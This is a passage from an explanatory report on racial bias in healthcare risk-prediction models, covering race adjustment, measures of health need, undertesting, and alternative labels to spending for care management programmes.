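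The race-blind model had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The adjusted model was better calibrated for both groups, and this raised the Black share of participants above the median risk from 66.1% to 74.4% without any target for representation. Given the makeup of the sample, about 54% of Black participants were then in the high-risk half, up from about 48%, and about 41% of White participants were, down from about 55%. Selection parity would have put 50% of each group in that half.

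The adjustment helped much less with identifying which individuals would develop cancer. The AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who develops the disease above one who does not, rose only from 0.606 to 0.613. The researchers caution that unreliable reporting may not explain the whole effect, although their results held after they controlled for income, education and insurance.

The evidence from breast cancer is similar. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports that a model without race and ethnicity predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers among Black women as occurred. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share the model had rated at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5% when race and ethnicity were removed.

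*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found the reverse for emergency patients. Adding race lowered the share of Black and Hispanic patients' admissions that the model identified. This may be because hospital staff decide whom to admit, so a model that includes race can learn any tendency to admit some groups less readily. Zink and colleagues also warn that race adjustment may not help when the label is biased, as a spending label can be.

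### Why race adjustment is contested

Critics point to race adjustments that have harmed Black patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a kidney function formula that raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* raises another objection, that race may stand in for unmeasured social conditions, so the predictions reflect structural inequality.

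The economists Charles Manski, John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani have questioned the case for removing race from risk models. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) sets out their side of the debate and argues that critics have not explained why a social construct should not be used as a predictor. Risk that comes from poverty or poor access still matters to a care programme, and a model that leaves it out will underestimate some patients' need.

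Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to exclude race, such as guarding against the idea that racial differences are biological, but they show that excluding it can lead to worse screening decisions. In their diabetes data, a race-blind model failed to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and recommended it for about 9% of White patients who could expect its drawbacks to outweigh its benefits.

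The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease leave out race and offer an optional substitute, a deprivation index based on the patient's postcode. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* put race back into a model for a high-risk group, partly because an area's average can be wrong for an individual resident. Within three years, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients in the study had a cardiovascular event. The researchers estimated that removing race would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about 3 percentage points.

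## How need is measured, and why the verdict depends on the measure

Researchers who model cancer risk can check their predictions against cancer registries, but no registry records health need, so analysts have to use a stand-in, such as a count of diagnoses, a blood test or the number of nights in hospital. Poor access to care distorts all the usual stand-ins, some upwards and some downwards. Flagged patients from different groups can therefore look equally sick on one measure but not on another.

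### What each measure captures

A count of chronic conditions covers many diseases and is easy to compute from claims. It includes an illness only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so it undercounts illness in people who seldom see a doctor. According to *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025), 21.5% of Black people in the 2016 MEPS data had no health spending that year, compared with 9.4% of White people. Someone with no spending will rarely have received a new diagnosis. A simple count also gives mild and severe illness the same weight.

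Blood pressure readings and laboratory results show how severe an illness is and can reveal disease that nobody has diagnosed, but treatment changes them. A patient whose medicines keep blood sugar normal looks healthy on an HbA1c test, although keeping it there may take a great deal of care. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking prediction models before hospitals adopt them, reports a similar effect with cholesterol. In a test group of only 61 people from a heart disease dataset, those with higher predicted risk tended to have lower cholesterol (a correlation of −0.38), which the researchers attributed to older patients taking drugs to lower it. Laboratory values therefore show illness that care has not yet controlled, which may be the most useful information for a care management programme.

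Self-rated health doesn't depend on a doctor, and it reflects pain, tiredness and disability that claims can miss. But people can only rate what they know about, so someone with undetected high blood pressure has no reason to give a worse rating. The gap between groups can also change over time. In the 2009 MEPS data, 24.8% of White people and 21.5% of Black people rated their health as excellent. In 2016, the shares were 22.1% and 22.3%. White people were about six years older than Black people in the 2016 data, so nearly equal ratings do not imply equal health at the same age.

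Emergency visits and hospital stays are signs of serious illness, but they are also forms of care, and poor access can raise one count while lowering the other. People without a regular doctor may go to an emergency department for problems that a clinic could have handled, but a hospital stay requires a doctor's decision to admit. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits by Black and White adults at two teaching hospitals. They matched visits by the patient's age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a rating of urgency that a nurse usually assigns on arrival. At the Boston hospital, doctors admitted 37.7% of the White patients and 35.0% of the Black patients. Counting admissions would make the White patients look slightly sicker, even though nurses had rated the two groups as equally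 urgent.

Access also affects how often patients come back. In *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) studied heart failure patients at a New York hospital system. They estimated that Black patients saw a provider for heart failure 10% less often than White patients with equally severe disease. Black and Asian patients also tended to be sicker when they first came for care. The researchers proved that a model that ignores these differences underestimates severity in the disadvantaged group, and correcting for them increased the share of Black and Hispanic patients whom their model identified as high-risk. The correction assumes that a given severity produces the same symptoms and test results in every group. Without that assumption, it would be impossible to tell from the records whether groups differed in illness or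 in access, as it was from spending records alone in the worked model.

Records are least likely to miss deaths, and a death register includes people who never saw a doctor. But death is a narrow measure of need, because arthritis or depression can disable someone for decades without killing them. It also reflects both illness and the quality of care, since people with poor access to care are more likely to die of a treatable disease.

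### The direction of a gap can change

The group with more recorded illness differs between the two datasets researchers have used most to study spending labels. The table compares Black and White people across each full dataset, before any flagging.

| Measure | MEPS, 2015–16 panel | Audited hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 9% fewer (1.80 against 1.97) | 58% more (1.90 against 1.20) |
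| Self-rated physical health | Worse by 0.15 on a five-point scale | No figures |
| Emergency visits | Slightly more | Nearly twice as many |
| Average spending | 32% lower | 12% higher |

Part of the disagreement comes from who is in the data. Every patient in the hospital audit had insurance and a primary care doctor, so most had regular chances to receive a diagnosis. MEPS includes people with neither. Age contributes too, because people accumulate chronic conditions as they get older and the White people in both datasets were older. Adjusting for age would help an analyst find out whether doctors are missing illness in one group. But it would be a mistake when comparing the needs of flagged patients, because older people's extra illness is real and a care programme must address it.

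In MEPS, the choice of measure can reverse the verdict on a correction. After reweighing, the flagged White people had slightly more chronic conditions than the flagged Black people, but the flagged Black people spent more nights in hospital. An auditor could report that reweighing went too far based on chronic conditions, or that it didn't go far enough based on hospital nights.

Singh and Ramamurthy, who ran that experiment, considered measures of health "obviously preferable" to spending for decisions about patients. They pointed to MEPS files they had not used, which list prescriptions and the diagnoses people received during emergency visits and hospital stays. Those files would describe severity better than a count, but they still cover only people who reached care.

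### When a missing test counts as a healthy result

Laboratory results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test, and many developers treat everyone else as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examined what this does to a model. In their notation,

recorded label = true label × tested

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An untested patient gets a recorded label of 0 whether or not they have the disease. Developers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else, and reviewing every patient's chart costs too much.

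The researchers call it disparate censorship when doctors test one group more often than another, and undertesting when doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Different testing rates alone could reflect differences in illness, so only undertesting is evidence of a distorted record.

They found different testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The first two columns of the table cover 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients. The last two columns give the results after matching from the 2024 study of emergency visits at the same hospital.

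| Test | White, all admissions | Black, all admissions | White, matched emergency visits | Black, matched emergency visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel (includes blood sugar and kidney function) | 71.3% | 63.7% | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture (for infection) | 15.2% | 13.0% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (for heart damage) | 8.7% | 8.6% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

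The first two columns show how much a missing result could matter. Suppose 100 patients in each group have kidney disease and doctors order the metabolic panel without regard to who has the disease. The records would show about 71 of the cases among White patients and 64 of those among Black patients.

The matched figures suggest that undertesting in emergency departments is real but small. Matching reduced the gap in blood count testing among emergency visits from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. The troponin gap was in the opposite direction, with Black patients tested more often. Results at the second hospital, in Michigan, were similar. Staff may assign triage scores differently to Black and White patients with the same problem, so Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis without matching on those scores and got similar results. Neither study covers people who never reached a hospital,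 and doctors often find diabetes and kidney disease through routine tests in primary care, where testing gaps could be larger.

Undertesting skews a model's rankings between groups most when it affects the sicker group. In the 2022 study, the researchers simulated two groups with different average risk. Simulated clinicians tested everyone above a risk threshold, plus a random 5% of the rest. The researchers then trained a model on the recorded labels and measured how often it ranked a true case from one group above a healthy person from the other. With equal thresholds, this rate differed by 3.9 percentage points depending on which group the true case came from. Raising the testing threshold for the higher-risk group widened the difference to as much as 16.6 points. Raising it for the lower-risk group left the difference between 4 and 6 points.

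The contrast arises because the sicker group has more cases to miss. If the two groups had the same risk and the same recorded characteristics, undertesting one would create no such gap, because the model could not treat them differently. Black patients at the audited hospital were sicker, so undertesting them would create a harmful gap.

A follow-up, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), notes that a model trained only on tested patients can still estimate risk correctly in principle if the recorded inputs explain who has the disease. But if doctors order tests because of something they see but do not write down, the tested patients differ from the untested in ways the model can't correct for.

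### Diabetes by diagnosis and by blood test

The cleanest way to avoid undertesting is to test everyone, as the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) does for diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used its 2011–2018 data on 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 to compare doctors' diagnoses with a combined definition that also counts cases found by blood test.

A model trained on diagnoses, as theirs was, can be well calibrated for diagnoses in every group, and it would then pass an audit that measured need by diagnoses. Their model's underestimates of risk appeared only under the combined definition, and they were worst for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

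Suppose doctors have diagnosed 75% of the cases in one group and 50% in the other. A risk score of 1.5% that accurately predicts diagnoses in both groups then corresponds to a true risk of 2% in the first group and 3% in the second. If screening is worthwhile above a true risk of 1.5%, a cut-off at a score of 1.5% misses people with true risks between 1.5% and 2% in the first group and between 1.5% and 3% in the second.

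The combined definition also handles the treatment problem, because it includes people with a diagnosis even if medicine keeps their blood sugar normal. Few other needs have such a convenient test, and there is no comparable test for frailty or for having several illnesses at once. The method also can't be applied to MEPS, which records spending but takes no blood samples.

### Three conditions for a measure of need

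Bellibatlu and colleagues propose rules for which measures of need an audit may use. A measure must be independent of the label, so it can't be the label itself or be computed from the data used to build the label. A clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need rather than use of care. It must also come from outside the model's data pipeline.

The researchers' examples of suitable measures are severity scores that nurses record during care, triage levels, and deaths after discharge, taken from an outside source. Inputs to the model are unsuitable, as are counts of later hospital or clinic use that reflect the same barriers the audit is looking for. If no available measure meets the conditions, the researchers advise treating the result as diagnostic only, neither passing nor failing the model, and say the developer should find a better measure. They give the same advice when two measures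 lead to different verdicts.

The check has two parts. The rank correlation between score and need, which is 1 when both put patients in the same order, should be at least 0.70. In each group, the average score should be within 0.10 of the average need, with both on the same scale. The researchers computed the correlation for several models, measuring need first by the outcome the model predicts and then by another measure.

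| Data | Outcome predicted | Correlation with the outcome | Correlation with another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated patients | Adverse clinical event | 0.73 | 0.60 (index of other illnesses) |
| US hospital patients with diabetes | Readmission | 0.15 | 0.76 (number of inpatient visits) |
| National interview survey, 2023 | Diagnosed diabetes | 0.37 | 0.72 (self-rated health) |
| NHANES, 2021–23 | Diagnosed diabetes | 0.54 | 0.83 (HbA1c) |

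In every row, one measure passes the 0.70 threshold and the other does not. None of the alternatives meets the three conditions, because each was an input to the model or was calculated from its inputs. This helps explain why most of the correlations in the last column are high.

Some of the low correlations are a matter of arithmetic. When the outcome is yes or no, even a score that ranks every case above every non-case can reach a rank correlation of only

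√(3 × p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of people who are cases. In the 2023 survey, 11.2% of people had diagnosed diabetes, so no model could score above 0.55 against that outcome. A bar of 0.70 makes sense for a graded measure of need but not for a rare diagnosis.

A risk score can correlate highly with need and still miss many high-need patients at the cut-off. In the worked model's large-shortfall example, predicted spending and true need have a correlation of about 0.98 across all patients, but a single cut-off on spending reaches only 51% of group B's high-need patients. Comparing group averages would be more likely to reveal the shortfall, if the score and the measure of need share a scale.

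The conditions also omit an essential requirement, that a measure be equally accurate in each group. Triage levels meet the conditions even though staff may rate patients of different races differently. At the audited hospital, the laboratory results come closer to meeting them than the count of chronic conditions does, because the vendor's score used diagnoses but not test results.

The framework's software excludes the need check from its overall pass or fail result. A model with the same bias as the hospital's score could therefore pass the remaining tests, which either use the model's own label or do not involve need.

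### Testing whether flagged patients look alike

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tried to detect a biased label without first choosing a measure of need. They reasoned that a good label should select similar patients from each group. They therefore treated a label as biased if the records of flagged Black and White patients came from different distributions, even when the model predicted the label equally well for both groups.

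Their method, AEquity, compares the groups through an autoencoder, a model that compresses each patient's record into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on samples of increasing size from one group and record the error in the rebuilt records each time.
2. Fit a curve to the errors, which fall as the sample grows.
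3. Use the second derivative of the curve, which describes how quickly it flattens, to estimate how many patients the model needs. The group's score is the base-2 logarithm of that number.
4. Repeat for the other group and compare the scores.

A higher score means a group's records are harder to learn. The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 1 means one group needs twice as many patients as the other.

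The researchers applied this to a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, from public data based on the hospital audit. They compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as labels. Among the patients at highest risk under the total-cost label, the scores of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 39% more patients than the other. Under the chronic-conditions label, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the difference was not distinguishable from zero, though the upper end would still mean a difference of about 12% in the number of patients needed.

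The result agrees with the audit's finding that the cost label was the source of the bias, and it required only a small sample. But the score measures how hard a group's records are to learn, not directly how sick the group is. If every flagged patient in group B had one more condition than a counterpart in group A, the two sets of records could be equally easy to learn, and the scores would match despite the need gap. The scores could also differ when neither group is sicker on average, because one group's illnesses are more varied or its records patchier.

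Some of the similarity under the chronic-conditions label may also come from the selection itself, because people chosen for having many diagnoses will tend to resemble one another in their diagnoses. Even a fair ranking doesn't guarantee identical distributions of need. In the worked model, a single cut-off on true need still left flagged patients in the sicker group slightly needier on average. The autoencoder uses only the records, so illness that no doctor has recorded can't affect the score directly.

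Below the high-risk group, where patients end up if the label wrongly ranks them too low, the differences between Black and White patients were statistically significant under all three labels, though smallest for chronic conditions. Gulamali and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference could come from the mix of patients or from gaps in the sample. They acknowledge that the method can't confirm poor access as a cause without data on access. They also note that after the method detects a distorted label, producing a better one still takes clinical expertise and money.

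Developers can use AEquity only to choose among labels they supply. The researchers also used it on NHANES data from 47,261 people to choose a label for predicting death. The scores of Black and White people differed by 1.00 when the label was death within one year and by 0.60 when it was death within five years. The researchers chose the five-year label because the difference was smaller, though still far from zero.

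## Changing what the model predicts

AEquity can help a developer choose between labels, but someone has to find a better label first. In the worked model's large-shortfall example, a single cut-off on spending leaves a need gap of 0.5, equal to the spending shortfall. If a developer replaces spending with a label whose shortfall is only 0.1, the need gap at the cut-off falls to 0.1, and coverage of B's high-need patients rises from 51% to about 89%. Selection parity on spending leaves a gap of 0.3 and covers 68% of those patients. The better label flags 9.2% of A and 13.0% of B, so it would fail a test for equal selection rates.

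### Three labels at the audited hospital

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's own data, using the same inputs and methods and leaving out race. The first predicted total spending in the following year. The second predicted avoidable spending, which they defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data, tested it on the remaining third and flagged the patients with the top 3% of scores.

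They had a reason for each alternative to total spending. Care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it tends to raise spending on primary care and help at home, so total spending is an odd target even for a programme meant to save money. Care managers also help patients control chronic conditions, so the patients with the most active conditions are natural candidates.

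The table shows what share of each outcome the flagged 3% accounted for, and what share of them were Black.

| Label | Share of total spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

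Patients at the hospital averaged about 1.3 active conditions and $7,600 in spending a year. Patients flagged by the total-spending model therefore averaged roughly 4.5 conditions and $42,000, while those flagged by the conditions model averaged roughly 6.3 conditions and $31,000. The conditions model found sicker patients but predicted spending less accurately.

The Black share of the flagged group nearly doubled when the model predicted conditions instead of total spending. If the test data had the same racial mix as the whole sample, the total-spending model flagged 3.6% of Black patients and 2.9% of White patients, and the conditions model flagged 6.7% and 2.5%. Each step away from total spending widened the gap between the two groups' rates. Applying selection parity to the conditions model would bring both rates to 3%, so fewer Black patients would be flagged than under the total-spending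 model.

The total-spending model flagged a smaller share of Black patients than the vendor's score did (14.1% against 17.7%), although both predicted spending. The vendor trained its model on national data, whereas the researchers fitted theirs to spending at this hospital. Fitting a spending model to local data therefore did not help Black patients here and may have hurt them.

To compare two labels, Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether

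P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t)

where R and R′ are the scores from the two models and t is a cut-off that flags the same number of patients. A large difference proves that the choice of label matters, but it does not prove which label is better. For that, the researchers needed evidence about illness. The conditions model has an advantage in the table because one column measures the outcome it was built to predict. The avoidable-spending model is a fairer test, since it never used a count of conditions as its label. It still found patients with about a quarter more conditions than the total-spending model did, and half as many Black patients again.

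The article reports the racial make-up of each flagged group, but not how sick Black and White patients were at the cut-off under each label. The vendor's test comes closer to measuring this.

### The manufacturer's index

After the vendor confirmed the bias in its national data, it worked with the researchers on a new label. The company kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced future spending with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. With the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The index reduced this excess to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

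Only the label changed, so the label must account for the improvement. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers need different data, rather than a special statistical technique, to remove race from a model's predictions, and that getting this data takes knowledge of medicine and several rounds of trial and error.

The 84% may overstate the true reduction in the need gap for two reasons. The index still included a cost prediction, so it kept part of the spending shortfall. The test also measured success by counting recorded conditions, which leaves out undiagnosed illness, and the health part of the index probably relied on the same kind of record. The 84% is also a total across patients at every score, so the gap at the cut-off could have shrunk by more or less.

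It is unclear whether Optum, the UnitedHealth business behind Impact Pro, ever sold the improved version. Soon after the audit appeared, PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that Optum was working with the researchers on a fix. In *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, Senator Ron Wyden's office announced letters asking two federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth, what they were doing about such bias.

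More than four years later, Obermeyer testified at a Senate hearing (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). He said he had worked unpaid with the company's technical staff to rebuild the model so that it predicted a different outcome, which made it much less biased. He did not know whether the company was now selling the rebuilt version or the original. He also said that none of the companies with models of this kind had publicly disavowed them. In his written statement (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024), he added that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

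### Predicting hospital use in the national survey

The MEPS data are public, so anyone can repeat a label experiment on them. Singh kept the panels and model type from the earlier reweighing study but changed the label. A person counted as a case if they had at least one inpatient stay or at least two emergency visits in the second year. He required two emergency visits so that a single visit after an accident would not count. As before, he flagged the top 10% of scores.

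The table compares this label with the spending label, before and after reweighing. Each cell gives the figure for White people first, then for Black people. Higher health ratings mean worse health.

| Measure | Spending label | Spending label, reweighed | Hospital-use label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 10.7% / 6.8% | 9.9% / 11.0% | 9.7% / 11.2% |
| Chronic conditions | 4.89 / 5.18 | 4.96 / 4.84 | 4.76 / 4.31 |
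| Physical health | 3.55 / 3.90 | 3.58 / 3.62 | 3.57 / 3.59 |
| Mental health | 2.53 / 2.99 | 2.57 / 2.76 | 2.67 / 2.79 |
| Average spending | $17,800 / $16,200 | $18,400 / $16,200 | $16,900 / $14,500 |

Reweighing and the hospital-use label led to almost identical selection rates, so an auditor could not tell the two methods apart from those rates. But they flagged different kinds of people. Unlike reweighing, a new label can change how people rank within each group. In both groups, the people flagged for likely hospital use had fewer diagnosed conditions and lower spending than those flagged after reweighing. On average, they also rated their mental health slightly worse.

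Black people flagged under the hospital-use label had 0.45 fewer conditions than flagged White people, a larger gap than after reweighing. This is about 9% fewer, the same relative gap as in the whole survey population. The two groups rated their physical health almost equally, and Black people rated their mental health slightly worse.

The groups also differ in their kinds of illness, which the counts don't show. Among flagged people, 42% of Black people and 31% of White people had diabetes, and 85% and 79% had high blood pressure. Cancer was more common among the White people (33% against 18%), as was emphysema (11% against 5%). Diabetes and high blood pressure respond well to the regular monitoring and medicine reviews that care managers provide, so the group with fewer conditions may have as much or more to gain.

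Singh offered two explanations for the gap in conditions. Black people may use hospitals more because they have less access to ordinary care, in which case the label exaggerates how ill they are, or they may be sicker than their diagnoses suggest. The self-ratings fit the second explanation better but do not rule out the first.

The evidence has other limits. Singh used one pair of panels and gave no confidence intervals, and only a few hundred of the flagged respondents were Black. He also did not report how many nights the flagged people spent in hospital, the measure on which reweighing had left the largest gap. The model's AUC was moderate, at 0.74.

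### Avoidable acute care in Medicaid

For a programme that aims to connect people with primary care, a useful label is hospital care that better primary care could have prevented. Patel, Baum and Basu (2024), in *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, built a model to predict such care in Medicaid. They drew a random sample of 10 million people from records covering 30.6 million in 26 states and Washington DC.

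The inputs came from a six-month period soon after each person enrolled, and the label came from the following six months. A person counted as a case if they had at least one emergency visit that a standard algorithm classed as non-emergent, or at least one hospital admission for a condition on AHRQ's list of those that good outpatient care can often control. About 10.6% of people were cases.

A standard logistic regression using demographic details and medical history identified 3.4% of the cases. The best model identified 11.3% without more frequent false alarms. It combined many decision trees, and its inputs also included trends in each person's visits and prescriptions, and local conditions such as air quality. Both models predicted the same label, so the threefold improvement came from the inputs and the method, not from replacing spending as the label.

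The evidence on race is harder to attribute to any single change. The best model identified 9.7% of cases among Black patients, 8.9% among White patients, 6.5% among Hispanic patients and 6.3% among other patients. All four rates are below the overall 11.3%, perhaps because about a quarter of patients had no recorded race. Patel and colleagues described the higher rate for Black patients as a reversal of the pattern in standard cost-based models, which detect a lower share of cases among Black patients. After they removed race from the inputs, the rate for Black patients fell but stayed above that for White patients.

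They also tested a widely used Medicaid cost model, the Chronic Illness and Disability Payment System, in the six states that reported costs. It predicted less than was actually spent on Black patients and more than was actually spent on White patients, with differences of $11 to $46 a month. This prediction error adds to the shortfall in spending on Black patients. A new model that also predicted cost narrowed the differences to between $5 and $25. Better inputs and methods can correct the prediction error, but even a perfect forecast of spending would include the shortfall.

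The comparison by race uses the model's own label, so it measures how many of the people who went to hospital the model identified, not how many of the people who were sick. Even so, the label suits the purpose of these programmes better than spending does. The outreach is meant to find people who use the emergency department because they have no regular doctor, and they would rank low on a spending score because they generate few costs elsewhere. The lower rates for Hispanic patients show that a label can help one underserved group more than another.

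### When spending is the only label

An insurer may have only claims data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that its developers can still limit the damage from a biased label by choosing the model's inputs carefully. On the synthetic hospital data, their 128-input model selected more high-need patients and more Black patients than the 150-input model.

To state their condition, let Y be need, Y′ be spending, Z be the input in question and X be all the other inputs. Leaving Z out improves predictions of need if

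sign(Cov(Y, Z | X)) = −sign(Cov(Y′, Z | X))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The bar means the comparison is among patients with the same X. Among those patients, Z goes with higher spending but less need, or the reverse. The result also requires the spending forecast to be linear in Z, which it always is when Z is a yes-or-no input.

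Race is a likely case if Black patients, besides costing less than White patients with the same recorded conditions, also have more undiagnosed illness.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain how such opposite signs arise with an example from policing. Two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same record there. A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests will correctly forecast more arrests for this person but wrongly imply more crime. Something similar could happen with access to care. If two patients have the same diagnoses but one sees specialists far more easily, the other may well have more undiagnosed illness. A model that includes ease of access will give the higher score to the patient who is probably healthier.

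Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their proof implies a broader rule when spending and need both vary linearly with Z. Suppose that for each extra unit of Z, predicted spending changes by g and actual need by h, measured on the same scale. The prediction of need is then off by g − h per unit of Z if the model includes Z, and by h if it doesn't. If g is positive, dropping Z helps whenever h is less than half of g. For example, living near a specialist clinic might raise a patient's spending by as much as one extra chronic condition would, while such patients have only 0.2 extra conditions. Including clinic distance would then make the prediction wrong by 0.8 conditions, and leaving it out would make it wrong by 0.2.

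A developer can estimate g from claims but needs some measure of need to estimate h. Using data on 25,918 felony arrests, the researchers simulated true offending under a range of assumptions. Whether a model with location did better than one without it depended on the assumed link between location and crime. They suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group, large enough to compare sets of inputs but too small to train a model on. A health plan could do this by offering blood tests and a health survey to a random sample of its members.

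Dropping inputs has limits. The theorem covers average error over all patients, not which patients rank above a programme's cut-off, although the hospital data showed the same advantage there. The smaller model also still predicted spending. It weighted each illness by what the health system spends on it, so it would give too little weight to a disease that mainly affects patients with poor access.

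### Choosing inputs by expert rubric

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes a routine way to choose inputs, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did not provide. The method keeps only what experts consider relevant. Isley and colleagues tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, and nobody has yet shown that it works on health records.

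Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's, each by an average of up to 2.5 points.

Developers often feed such documents to a model as embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Although the researchers had left gender out of the inputs, a model could predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings almost perfectly (AUC 0.996), so it reproduced the bias. When the bias was largest, the share of women in a simulated class of the top 20% of applicants fell to almost zero.

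As an alternative, the researchers worked with admissions staff to write 396 criteria covering areas such as coursework, grades, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. A language model then scored each application on every criterion. Gender was much harder to predict from these scores (an AUC of 0.617). A model trained on them with the same biased label showed almost no gender bias, and the 20% of applicants it ranked highest had higher true scores than the classes chosen by the other methods, at every level of bias.

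The researchers also tried removing all gender information from the embeddings. This pushes selection towards parity, and it produced a weaker class than the rubric did, probably because it also discarded real differences between the male and female applicants. A care programme that flags every group at equal rates likewise ignores the greater need of a sicker group.

Health records are a harder case for two reasons. First, the artificial bias depended only on gender, so a model that could not detect gender could learn little of it. A spending shortfall depends partly on things that belong in any medical rubric, such as which diseases a patient has. When Isley and colleagues instead simulated a bias in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, the rubric model's classes got worse as the bias grew, because undergraduate subject was one of the criteria. Second, admissions officers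 base their scores almost entirely on the application, whereas much of a patient's need may never be recorded.

A rubric also leaves out group membership by design. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a drawback in medicine, where group membership sometimes helps predict risk, as race did in the colorectal cancer model.

### What the new labels still miss

A hospital-use label counts a sick person who stays away from hospital as a non-case. Singh raised this objection to his own study and planned to look for people who were ill but had no hospital use. If their records resemble those of people who do go to hospital, the model will give both similar scores and the omission will do less harm. The harm is greater when staying away is common across a group that the model can identify from its inputs. Singh's model included race, so it could have learned a lower risk for any racial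 group that avoided hospitals.

A label based on chronic conditions can count people who have not had a health crisis, but it misses conditions that were never diagnosed. It is therefore less reliable for a population with many uninsured people than it was at the audited hospital. In MEPS, Black people had fewer recorded conditions than White people, so a conditions label might flag fewer Black people than their health ratings would justify.

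Poor access to care can bias these labels in different directions. It lowers spending and diagnoses but can raise emergency visits. An index that combines hospital use with diagnoses could therefore cancel some of the bias. The manufacturer's index apparently combined diagnoses with spending, which are biased in the same direction. How much of the bias cancels depends on the weights, and developers can only guess at the right weights without an independent measure of need.

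A less ambitious check is to train models on several labels and compare which patients each one flags. Patients whom every model flags are a safe choice. For patients whom only one model flags, the choice of label determines whether they get help, so a nurse could review their records before the programme allocates the remaining places.

### Why buyers may still want spending forecasts

Some customers want a model that predicts spending. Insurers use forecasts to set premiums, and hospitals increasingly have contracts that make them pay part of the bill when their patients cost more than expected. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the researchers linked hospitals' use of tools such as Impact Pro to these contracts. UnitedHealth replied to the audit that its model was designed to predict cost, and that the product also used more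 than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care.

A hospital can keep a spending model for its budget and use another model to choose patients for extra care. The harm arises when it uses one score for both. In his 2024 statement, Obermeyer said that many developers claimed their cost models predicted health risks or needs, and argued that they should not be able to make that claim.

The hospital experiments also suggest that a buyer who wants to save money would lose less than it might expect by no longer ranking patients by total cost. Patients flagged by the conditions model accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than those flagged by the spending model (12.1% against 16.5%). But they accounted for almost as much of the spending on emergency visits and hospital stays (18.2% against 18.7%), which care management tries to reduce. Patients flagged by the avoidable-spending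 model accounted for the most, at 21.5%. Not all of that spending is preventable, but a programme that hopes to pay for itself by keeping patients out of hospital has a financial reason to stop ranking them by total cost.

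## What happens after the flag: enrolment, benefit and the health of the whole group

A better label puts sicker patients on the list, but their health improves only if the programme gives them a place, they take part, and the care works. These steps multiply:

gain per flagged patient = share given a place × share of those who take part × average benefit to those who take part

*Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* describes a "staircase effect", in which a group's disadvantage can add up at each step from screening to keeping up with treatment. If patients in group B pass each of four steps 90% as often as patients in group A, they complete all four only 66% as often, even if the list of flagged patients was fair.

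### Doctors' decisions about who gets a place

At the audited hospital, patients were enrolled in the care management programme in 1.3% of patient-years. The score automatically identified the top 3% of patients, so more than half of them were not enrolled, even if every place went to someone in that group. Enrolment depended largely on how primary care doctors responded to the scores, and partly on eligibility criteria, such as which practice a patient attended.

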